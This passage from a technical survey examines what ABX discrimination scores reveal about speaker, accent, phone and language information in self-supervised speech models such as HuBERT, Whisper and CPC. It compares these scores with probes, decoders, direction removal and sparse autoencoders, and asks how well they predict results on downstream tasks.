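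Every recording appears once with a familiar model and once with an unfamiliar one, so a distinctive microphone helps both. Across 36 pairs of languages from Common Voice, the speaker error rate was on average 13.8% higher (in relative terms) with the unfamiliar model. The effect was larger for unrelated languages. Pairs from the same family averaged 6% and pairs from different families 21%. (The paper's text attaches these two figures to the wrong groups, but seven of the nine languages are Indo-European, which makes 21 same-family pairs, and the 6% belongs to the group of 21.)

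A model trained on Common Voice might also have adapted to the recording equipment typical of one language's volunteers. The study's other experiment is less open to this objection, because its models were trained on audiobooks and tested on a different corpus. The speaker error was 19% higher with the unfamiliar model for English and Finnish, and 11% higher for English and German. The effect disappeared when Finns and Germans read the English sentences.

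These results mean that a speaker error rate depends on the speakers' accent and on whether the model was trained on their language, as well as on the voices and the model themselves.

### Accent

An accent belongs partly to the speaker and partly to the speech sounds. Zhong and colleagues studied how much accent information speech tokens keep, because token-based speech generators often produce a different accent from the one they are meant to imitate.

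Zhong and colleagues took tokens from several layers of three 24-layer networks: HuBERT-Large, HuBERT-Large after further training on transcripts, and the encoder of Whisper, a recogniser trained on transcripts from the start. For the layer comparison, every token came from a list of 1,024 codes. The recordings came from VCTK, a corpus of native English speakers, which the team divided into 13 accent regions. They set aside 50 speakers for testing, three or four from each region.

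Each accent triplet consists of the same word spoken by three different people, as in the earlier "water" example. The triplets match words rather than phones because two accents may use different phones for the same word. Even with four test speakers in each of two regions, there are only 48 ways to assign speakers to a triplet. Zhong and colleagues also ran phone and speaker tests on the same test speakers for comparison.

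Many words sound much the same in two accents, so they selected revealing ones in three steps:

1. They took the 100 most frequent words in the recordings of 45 other speakers, who came from four regions.
2. For every combination of a word and two accents, they computed an ABX error rate with GenAID, a network trained with accent labels to identify accents.
3. They kept the 10% of combinations with the lowest error rates and averaged the test speakers' results over these.

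GenAID had an error rate of 9.87% on the final test, which Zhong and colleagues take as confirmation that the test is valid. The result does show that the triplets contain enough accent information for a representation to get about nine out of ten right. But the words were also chosen using GenAID, which gives it an advantage even though the speakers were new. This selection may have left out words whose accent shows up mainly in HuBERT's representations.

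The tokens did much worse than GenAID at every layer. Among HuBERT's layers, accent was easiest to detect from distances at layer 12.

Zhong and colleagues also tested what a strong decoder could recover from the tokens. They trained a synthesiser to produce speech in a given speaker's voice from tokens and that speaker's identity. They used it to convert tokens from 46 people with 12 accents into speech in the voices of four people from Southern England. If a Scottish speaker's tokens produce speech with a Scottish accent in one of these voices, the accent must have come from the tokens. Separate networks measured how similar the output was to the original in accent, voice and pronunciation.

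| Property | HuBERT layers where it was most recoverable |
|---|---|
| Speaker | 3 |
| Accent | 6 and 9 |
| Phones | 9 and 12 |

Accent lies between speaker and phones in this list, as one would expect, since it is partly a property of the speaker and partly phonetic. But its two measures give different layers, 12 for the ABX test and 6 and 9 for the synthesiser. Zhong and colleagues explain that the earlier layers keep more acoustic detail, which a powerful synthesiser can use.

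The design of the accent triplets may also contribute, because A and X always come from different people. Suppose the first component of a vector encodes the accent and the second the voice. In an early layer, X is at (0, 0), A at (0, 3) and B at (2, 1). X is 3 from A and 2.2 from B, so the triplet fails. If a later layer reduces accent differences to three quarters of their size and voice differences to a third, A moves to (0, 1) and B to (1.5, 0.33). The distances are then 1 and 1.5, so the triplet succeeds. The later layer has less information about accent, but voice differences no longer outweigh accent differences. A synthesiser can learn to use the first component alone, and the early layer is better for that.

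### Training on transcripts

Training on transcripts reduced accent information by both measures, mostly in the later layers. This may be because recognisers have to produce the same text for every accent. Whisper's accent information was most recoverable at layers 12 and 15, deeper than HuBERT's.

*Speaker Group Encoding in Self-supervised Speech Recognition Models* (Herron, Rossato and colleagues, 2026) came to a different conclusion using classifiers. They averaged the frames that wav2vec 2.0 and WavLM produced for short voice commands, then trained classifiers to predict the speakers' gender, age, dialect, ethnicity and whether English was their native language. Their first classifiers memorised which individuals belonged to which group. To prevent this, they compressed each vector to five numbers and trained the compression to leave out anything that identified an individual.

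Training the networks for speech recognition made gender and age much harder to read from the later layers, while dialect, ethnicity and native-speaker status stayed readable. Training them for speaker identification kept gender and age readable in the later layers but did not make the other three easier to read.

Both studies could be right, because they differ in many ways. A trained classifier can detect a weak accent signal that does not show up in distances between single words. Herron and colleagues used recordings of several seconds, in which pauses and rhythm can reveal a non-native speaker, and two of their eight dialect groups consist of non-native speakers. They also used continuous vectors instead of tokens. Their networks learned speech recognition from Common Voice, whose speakers have many accents, whereas Zhong and colleagues' HuBERT learned it from LibriSpeech. Running the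 accent ABX test on Herron and colleagues' networks would narrow down the possible explanations.

### Smaller codebooks

Some developers of speech generators use the size of the codebook to control what the tokens contain. Vevo, a system that imitates voices, takes its tokens from layer 18 of HuBERT-Large. According to the Vevo paper, a codebook of 32 codes holds only the content of speech, while one of 8,192 holds content and style, including accent.

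Zhong and colleagues varied the codebook from 32 to 2,048 codes for three layers. With fewer codes, accent, speaker and phonetic information all declined. Going from 1,024 codes to 32 sharply reduced similarity to the original accent and increased the distance from the original pronunciation by 20.4%. Changing the layer affected accent much more than changing the number of codes.

A set of 32 codes can't keep the content intact, because it carries at most 5 bits per frame and identifying one of 39 English speech sounds takes up to 5.3 bits. Some sounds therefore have to share a code, even if the tokens contain nothing about the speaker.

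Zhong and colleagues then designed two kinds of token. The accent column shows how similar the converted speech's accent is to the source speaker's. This similarity should be low for content tokens and high for the others.

| Tokens | Network and layer | Codes | Similarity to source accent | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vevo, content | HuBERT, 18 | 32 | 0.814 | 8.24% |
| New, content | HuBERT trained on transcripts, 18 | 256 | 0.808 | 5.23% |
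| Vevo, content and style | HuBERT, 18 | 8,192 | 0.892 | 4.25% |
| New, content and accent | HuBERT, 9 | 8,192 | 0.954 | 3.44% |

The last two rows differ only in the layer. Layer 9 preserved the accent better, and listeners' ratings of the accent also rose, from 2.39 to 3.61 for speakers from the American Midwest and from 3.16 to 3.59 for Scottish speakers. But layer 9 also let through more of the source speaker's voice, and listeners' ratings of similarity to the target voice fell from 3.18 to 2.65. Zhong and colleagues point out that listeners may hear a different accent as a different person, even when asked to ignore it.

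### Language tests

Language is a third property that ABX tests can measure alongside phones. In *Leveraging Audio-Visual Data to Reduce the Multilingual Gap in Self-Supervised Speech Models*, Cruz Blandón, Aldeneh and colleagues (2025) trained HuBERT-base models on about 1,000 hours of audiobooks in English, French, or an equal mix of the two. They then trained the models further on picture captions read in synthetic speech. Some models also learned to match each caption to its picture, while the others received only the audio.

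For the language test, Cruz Blandón and colleagues averaged the frames of each utterance and compared the averages by cosine distance. For the phone test, they used dynamic time warping. Each phone error rate given here is the mean of the within-speaker and across-speaker rates. They used the last layer for both tests.

| Training | Phone error rate | Language error rate |
|---|---|---|
| One language, with pictures | 6.34% | 22.98% |
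| Two languages, with pictures | 6.85% | 33.69% |
| One language, sound only | 7.11% | 37.16% |
| Two languages, sound only | 9.35% | 39.93% |

The networks rank in the same order on the language and phone tests, so those that separated languages better did not do worse on phones. Any voice can produce any phone, but English and French use different sets of phones, so a network that represents phones more precisely can also separate the two languages better.

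The networks trained on speech in only one language separated the two languages better than those trained on both. A network can give French different vectors from English without having been trained on French, since unfamiliar sounds may be enough. The language test used recordings from Common Voice, where the English and French volunteers are different people with different equipment. This may lower all four language error rates, but it can't easily explain the differences between the rows, because every network processed the same kind of test recordings. Cruz Blandón and colleagues suggest that the pictures help a bilingual network keep its languages apart, and that this reduces its phone errors, but they haven't established that one causes the other.

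## What a score shows about a model's internal features

A phone score and a speaker score computed on the same vectors don't necessarily trade off. For example, a vector could have two components, where the first is +1 for "beg" and −1 for "bag", and the second is +k when Mia speaks and −k when Tom speaks. The larger k is, the more the voice affects the vectors.

| Test | A | B | X | X to A | X to B |
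|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone across speakers | Mia, "beg" (1, k) | Mia, "bag" (−1, k) | Tom, "beg" (1, −k) | 2k | 2√(1 + k²) |
| Speaker across words | Mia, "beg" (1, k) | Tom, "beg" (1, −k) | Mia, "bag" (−1, k) | 2 | 2√(1 + k²) |
| Phone against speaker | Mia, "beg" (1, k) | Tom, "bag" (−1, −k) | Tom, "beg" (1, −k) | 2k | 2 |

As in the introduction's example, B is further from X than A is in the first two tests, so the phone test succeeds for every k and the speaker test succeeds for every k above zero. Training could double or halve k without changing either score.

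In the test of phone against speaker, A shares the word with X and B shares the speaker, so a triplet succeeds only if changing the speaker moves the vector less than changing the word (k below 1). This harder design shows which property moves the vectors further, as does measuring the distances from A instead of X. Swapping the labels A and B turns it into a speaker test, so the phone and speaker scores always add up to 100%.

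Real recordings of the same word also vary at random. The earlier formula for one component extends to two: a triplet is correct if the dot product (b − a)·(2x − a − b) is negative. In the phone test across speakers, this product averages −4 whatever k is. If every component varies with a standard deviation of σ, the standard deviation of the product is about σ√(32(1 + k²)). It grows with k because the distance between the two voices multiplies any random difference between A and B along the voice component. The phone score is therefore about Φ(4 / (σ√(32(1 + k²)))). These are the scores for σ = 0.5:

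| k | Phone across speakers | Speaker across words | Phone against speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 90% | 62% | 83% |
| 1 | 84% | 84% | 50% |
| 2 | 74% | over 99% | 3% |
| 4 | 63% | 100% | 0% |

The phone component is the same in all four rows, but the phone score falls from 90% to 63%. At k = 2, where the voice moves the vectors twice as far as the word does, the score is still 74%. With less noise, the phone score on the standard test falls more slowly as k grows. At σ = 0.1, k would have to reach 7 before the score fell to 84%. Halving σ at k = 1 raises both the phone score and the speaker score on the standard tests from 84% to 98%.

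### Present, accessible, dominant and used

Four different claims about a property such as speaker identity are easy to confuse:

- **Present:** the property affects the vectors, so some calculation, however complicated, could recover it from them.
- **Accessible:** the property shows directly in distances, or a simple probe can read it.
- **Dominant:** a change in the property moves the vectors further than a change in some competing property.
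- **Used:** the network's later layers, and in the end its output, depend on the property.

An ABX score reliably above 50%, on triplets without confounds, supports the claims that the property is present and accessible. Sun and colleagues make a similar distinction, writing that probing studies show that prosodic information exists in the vectors but not that it is prominent. Prominence here is relative to the random variation between recordings. A standard score doesn't compare one property with another, as the 74% at k = 2 shows, so a claim that one property dominates needs the harder triplets.

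An ABX score is not evidence that the network uses a property. The experimenter computes the distances after the network has run, so they play no part in its processing. Information about the microphone could pass through all 12 layers without affecting how any of them processes the speech.

A model's features can encode a property even when the score is near 50%. Suppose the vector for "beg" is (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and the vector for "bag" is (1, −1) or (−1, 1), depending on something irrelevant such as loudness. If X is a "beg" at (1, 1), then A, the other "beg", is equally likely to be 0 or 2.8 away, while B, the "bag", is always 2 away. The score is exactly 50%, and no straight line separates the two words. But multiplying the two components gives +1 for every "beg" and −1 for every "bag", so the vector fully determines the word. Likewise, the two tellings of the Na folk tale scored 54%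 against each other, but their vectors may still differ in ways that the distances don't show.

### What probes add

A probe can be accurate even when a distance-based score is low, as with the English and French utterances earlier. In the noisy example at k = 4, the phone score is 63%, but a classifier that uses only the first component is right 98% of the time.

Probes can also show how widely information is spread across a representation's components. de Seyssel, Lavechin and colleagues (2022), in *Probing phoneme, language and speaker information in unsupervised speech representations*, trained one CPC network on English audiobooks, one on French and one on both, with 3,200 hours for each. They averaged the frames of each phone into a vector of 256 components and trained linear classifiers to predict the speaker's gender and the language. They then retrained the classifiers with a penalty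 on weight size that forces most weights to zero.

| Network and property | Error, all 256 components | Error, strongest penalty | Components left |
|---|---|---|---|
| English network, gender | 5.8% | 10.0% | 2 |
| English network, language | 21.7% | 49.4% | 0 |
| Bilingual network, gender | 4.6% | 8.7% | 3 |
| Bilingual network, language | 8.2% | 13.2% | 1 |

A single component of the bilingual network was enough to tell the languages apart most of the time. The English network also separated them far better than chance, but only by combining many components, and the penalty eliminated this ability.

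The same team ran a within-speaker phone ABX test, and its results differed from the probes' results. After they replaced the vectors with tokens from a list of 50, the ABX error rate was 25.3% for the bilingual network, against 17.2% and 19.5% for the other two. Probes for the type of phone, such as fricative or vowel, had similar error rates on all three networks, from 28.1% to 30.7%. This may be because the probes' targets were types of phone, not individual phones. A network can separate fricatives from vowels well but "s" from "sh" poorly, which would raise only the ABX error rate.

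Part of a probe's result may come from the classifier, which can learn the task from its labels. For this reason, Pasad, Chien and colleagues (2024), in *What Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Know About Words?*, avoid probes for much of their analysis. They also trained a small recurrent network on the vectors with a modest number of labels, and it distinguished words almost perfectly. This is good evidence that the vectors contain information about word identity, but it doesn't show how much of the accuracy came from training the network.

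One control is to train the same probe on shuffled labels, which shows how much it can memorise. Another is to train it on vectors from an untrained network, as Mohamed, Liu and colleagues (2024) did in *Orthogonality and isotropy of speaker and phonetic information in self-supervised speech representations*. Their probes identified speakers less accurately from the last layers of wav2vec 2.0 and data2vec than from an untrained network.

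### How much a strong decoder can recover

A probe tests for one property at a time. Yeh and Tang (2024), in *Estimating the Completeness of Discrete Speech Units*, ask how much of the whole signal survives, which they call completeness. They define it as the mutual information between a representation R and the spectrogram X, the strength of 80 frequency bands in each frame:

I(R; X) = H(X) − H(X | R)

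H(X) is the uncertainty about the spectrogram X, and it is the same for every representation. H(X | R) is the uncertainty that remains once the representation R is known. Nobody can compute H(X | R) directly, but any decoder that predicts X from R sets an upper limit on it, since the best possible decoder would do at least as well. If we assume that the decoder's errors follow a normal distribution, this limit depends only on its mean squared error. A small error therefore shows that R contains much of the signal, but a large error may only mean that the decoder is poor.

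Yeh and Tang trained a convolutional decoder on layers 4 and 9 of HuBERT. They also used fairly strong classifiers to measure how accessible phone and speaker information was. Each token is one of 1,024 codes, and the residual is a vector minus the average vector for its code.

| Representation | Reconstruction error | Phone error rate | Speaker equal error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectrogram | 0 | 37.3% | 13.2% |
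| HuBERT, layer 4 | 39.6 | 11.6% | 4.4% |
| HuBERT, layer 9 | 54.2 | 7.3% | 6.5% |
| Tokens from layer 9 | 91.6 | 23.4% | 21.5% |
| Residual of layer 9 | not measured | 8.3% | 7.3% |

A layer can score higher on a phone test than an earlier layer even though it retains less information overall. Layer 9 retains less information than layer 4, but phones are easier to distinguish in it. Phones were hardest to distinguish in the spectrogram, which is complete by definition.

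The tokens identified speakers much better than the 50% expected from guessing, and the residual predicted phones far better than the tokens did. These results contradict both parts of an assumption developers sometimes make, that tokens keep the phones and discard the voice.

The speaker classifier used up to 12 seconds of speech, long enough for weak traces of the voice to add up, as they did in the longer snippets of Na. A speaker ABX test on short snippets could therefore score close to 50% even when the tokens identify the speaker well over a whole sentence.

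Yeh and Tang avoided the other common method, resynthesising speech and examining the result, because a synthesiser can add details that its input lacks. When Zhong and colleagues used resynthesis to study accent, the HuBERT layers that did best were different from those that did best on the ABX test.

### Finding directions and removing them

An ABX score is based on distances between whole vectors, so it can't show which component or direction is responsible for the result. In the two-component example, rotating every vector by 45 degrees around the origin moves the point (1, k) to ((1 − k)/√2, (1 + k)/√2), so each component then depends on both the word and the speaker. But the rotation changes no distances or angles, so every ABX score stays the same.

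An ABX test can still help to locate information if the experimenter removes a direction and runs the test again. Liu and colleagues did this with the speaker directions that they had found by averaging each speaker's frames. For a vector z and a direction v of length 1, they computed

z′ = z − (z·v)v

and repeated this for each direction. In the two-component example, removing v = (0, 1) turns (1, k) into (1, 0). With σ = 0.5 and k = 4, this would raise the phone score from 63% to 95% and lower the speaker score to 50%.

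They removed all 40 speaker directions from three networks. Two were CPC networks of different sizes, and the third, APC, predicts the next frame directly. These are the error rates before and after:

| Network | Speaker classifier | Phone classifier | Phone ABX within speaker | Phone ABX across speaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPC, large | 0.45% → 82.30% | 25.18% → 25.37% | 3.38% → 3.24% | 4.11% → 3.77% |
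| CPC, small | 10.21% → 84.69% | 36.47% → 37.20% | 6.22% → 5.22% | 8.10% → 6.73% |
| APC | 15.47% → 85.47% | 36.29% → 36.75% | 6.77% → 6.45% | 9.83% → 9.24% |

Before the removal, the large CPC network had a phone error rate of only 4.11% across speakers, but a linear classifier given a single 10-millisecond frame could identify which of 40 people was speaking with more than 99% accuracy.

The removal made phones easier to match without making them harder to classify, as one would expect if the voice had mainly been adding variation in directions separate from those that encode phones. Some speaker information remained, because the speaker classifier was still right 17.7% of the time (an error rate of 82.30%), against 2.5% for guessing.

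The gap between the across-speaker and within-speaker error rates also shrank less than one might expect, from 0.73 to 0.53 points in the large CPC network. Most of the gap must therefore come from something else. It may come from individual pronunciation, or from a voice shifting different phones in different ways, which a speaker's average over all phones can't capture.

The directions also carried over to new speakers. Liu and colleagues estimated them again from recordings of 251 other speakers and removed the top 57 from the large CPC network. The speaker classifier's error rate rose to 65.52%, and on a separate test set the phone error rate across speakers fell from 4.22% to 4.01%. When they removed many more directions, the phone error rate began to rise again, so the later directions apparently contained details of the 251 speakers or some phonetic information.

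These experiments show that the speaker directions affect the ABX score, but not that the network uses them, because no later layer processed the altered vectors. A test of whether it does would remove the directions in one layer, run the remaining layers on the result and measure how much the network's predictions change.

### Measuring how far two properties overlap

Removing speaker directions works well only if they are nearly perpendicular to the phone directions. Mohamed and colleagues developed a measure of how close to perpendicular they are, called Cumulative Residual Variance. They remove the speaker directions one at a time, starting with the one along which speakers differ most, and record how much of the variation among the phone averages is left after each step. They then plot the share that remains against the share of speaker variation removed, and the measure is the area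 under that curve.

In the two-component example the area is 1, because removing the voice component leaves the difference between "beg" and "bag" intact. If the speaker direction were at 45 degrees to the phone direction, removing it would leave half the variation and the area would be 0.5, and if the two were parallel, removing it would leave none of the variation.

All six trained networks in the study had a high value. An untrained HuBERT also had a fairly high value in its last layers, so training doesn't entirely explain the perpendicular directions. Across the layers of all the networks, a higher value went with better phone classification, with a rank correlation of 0.54. How evenly the 39 phone averages spread over the available directions was a much stronger predictor (0.94). For speakers, the same measure of spread predicted classification in only two of the six networks.

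These are correlations across layers, and neighbouring layers resemble each other. The accuracy comes from a linear classifier, which benefits when the categories are spread out in many directions. The study didn't test whether either measure predicts ABX scores.

Averaging by speaker and phone finds directions only for labelled properties, while sparse autoencoders search for directions without labels. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026) explains that sparse autoencoders are motivated by the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents more concepts than it has components by using overlapping directions. A sparse autoencoder learns many more directions than there are components, called features, and rebuilds each vector from only a few of them. Ideally, each feature represents one concept.

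In *AudioSAE*, Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on every layer of HuBERT-base and the Whisper-small encoder, using 2,800 hours of speech, music and other sounds. Each autoencoder had 6,144 features, eight times the number of components in the layer, and about 50 were active per frame. More than half of the features reappeared when they retrained the autoencoders from a different random start, but HuBERT's features mostly didn't match Whisper's.

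Aparin and colleagues tested classification of the speaker's gender, accent and emotion, and of background noise. They had to remove between 19% and 27% of the features, more than a thousand, to erase a concept. They count this as effective separation, but it is far from one feature per concept. If an experimenter finds a single "speaker feature", most of the speaker information is probably in other features.

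They also tested whether Whisper uses such features. Whisper sometimes transcribes speech when there is none, so they identified the features that best predicted these errors and shifted them in the direction opposite to the one associated with errors. They then converted the result back into an ordinary vector and let Whisper continue. False detections of speech fell by 70%, with hardly any increase in word errors on real speech. The change in output is evidence that Whisper uses whatever those features represent. Running speaker and phone ABX tests before and after the shift would show whether it also affected how well the vectors distinguish speakers and phones.

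### Predicting results on other tasks

Early evidence suggested that ABX scores predict results on other tasks. In *Phone and speaker spatial organization in self-supervised speech representations*, a statistic similar to an ABX score correlated at 0.84 with phone recognition and at 0.75 with speaker identification, though across only a few networks.

More recent comparisons are less favourable when the later system trains its own classifier. *GSLM2* reports SUPERB results for four networks of the same size. For phone and speech recognition, SUPERB keeps the network fixed and trains a classifier on a weighted mixture of the network's layers.

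| Network | ABX error rate | Phone recognition errors | Word errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpidR 2.0 | 2.83% | 4.34% | 6.61% |
| WavLM | 3.85% | 4.84% | 6.21% |
| SpidR | 3.92% | 5.17% | 7.23% |
| DinoSR | 5.30% | 3.66% | 4.78% |

DinoSR has the worst ABX error rate and the best recognition results. Poli and colleagues found the same reversal in 2025, and it persisted when they fine-tuned the whole network on transcripts. They suggest it may occur because the models represent phones and speakers in separate directions, so a trained classifier can rely mostly on the phone directions while an ABX distance includes both.

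DinoSR's ABX error rate is lowest at layer 5, but the recognition classifiers relied mostly on layer 11. The ABX score in the table therefore comes from a layer that those classifiers hardly used.

*GSLM2* also reports a test without a new classifier, and there the order of the models changes back. The test assigns each token to the phone it most often occurs with and counts the errors in the resulting phone sequence. On English, DinoSR's error rate was 45.0%, compared with 35.6% for SpidR and 35.0% for SpidR 2.0.

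Whisper's small English model has an ABX error rate of 8.83%, nearly twice HuBERT's 4.53%, although it turns speech into text and so must use phonetic information. Poli and colleagues suspect that training Whisper on several tasks makes this information less prominent in its vectors.

Poli and colleagues found strong correlations for language models that learn from speech tokens, but they also noted that SpidR's last layers did badly on nearly everything. A few very poor layers can produce a high correlation even if the ABX score can't rank the good layers. In *GSLM2*, the correlation for ABX changed sign depending on whether the developers compared versions of the network or layers within one version. They prefer word precision as a guide.

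The steps from SpidR to SpidR 2.0 show how each measure can mislead. Each figure below is an average over eight training runs, at the best layer for that measure. The last column gives a language model's average accuracy on tests of words, grammar and story endings.

| Version | ABX error rate | Word precision | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpidR | 5.16% | 58.3% | 63.9% |
| + new way of assigning codes | 4.82% | 61.3% | 58.3% |
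| + control of how many codes are in use | 4.12% | 68.0% | 66.7% |
| + normalisation | 3.58% | 72.3% | 69.1% |
| + lower learning rate (SpidR 2.0) | 2.88% | 69.2% | 70.1% |

The new way of assigning codes improved the ABX error rate and word precision but made the language model much worse, because the tokens became less informative without any control on the codes. Neither measure reflected this, since both were computed from the continuous vectors, while the language model received only the tokens. At the last step, the ABX error rate and the language model improved while word precision fell, so word precision isn't always the better guide to the language model's performance.

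A lower ABX error rate doesn't guarantee better synthetic speech. When the developers converted tokens back into audio, a speech recogniser had a word error rate of 1.91% on speech from SpidR's tokens and 3.35% on speech from SpidR 2.0's. They suggest that SpidR 2.0's longer, less varied units discard acoustic detail.

In *Spoken Language Modeling with Duration-Penalized Self-Supervised Units* (2025), a method that merged tokens into longer units substantially raised the ABX error rate. At about 190 bits per second, no system with longer units had a lower error rate than ordinary tokens from a list of 100. According to *GSLM2*, longer units can still help a language model with the meaning of whole sentences, so choosing units by ABX alone could rule them out too early.

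An ABX test is most likely to predict a later system's results if it uses the same layer and the same form of input (vectors or tokens) as that system. For each of the other claims, the table lists the test that would support it and a result that would not be enough.

| Claim | Test that would support it | Not enough on its own |
|---|---|---|
| The property is present | A strong decoder recovers it for new speakers, or the ABX score is reliably above 50% | A score near 50% as proof that it is absent |
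| The property is accessible | An ABX score above the range for shuffled labels, or a linear probe that beats the same probe on an untrained network | Recovery by a large decoder |
| The property dominates another | Triplets in which B shares the competing property with X and A doesn't | High scores on the standard phone or speaker test |
| A particular direction encodes the property | Scores for that property fall after its removal, and other scores don't | Any single ABX score |
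| The network uses the property | The network's output changes after an intervention in an earlier layer | A high score, an accurate probe, or removal from the final vectors |
| The representation suits a later task | Results on that task, or on a small version of it | The ABX score of a different layer, or of vectors when the system uses tokens |
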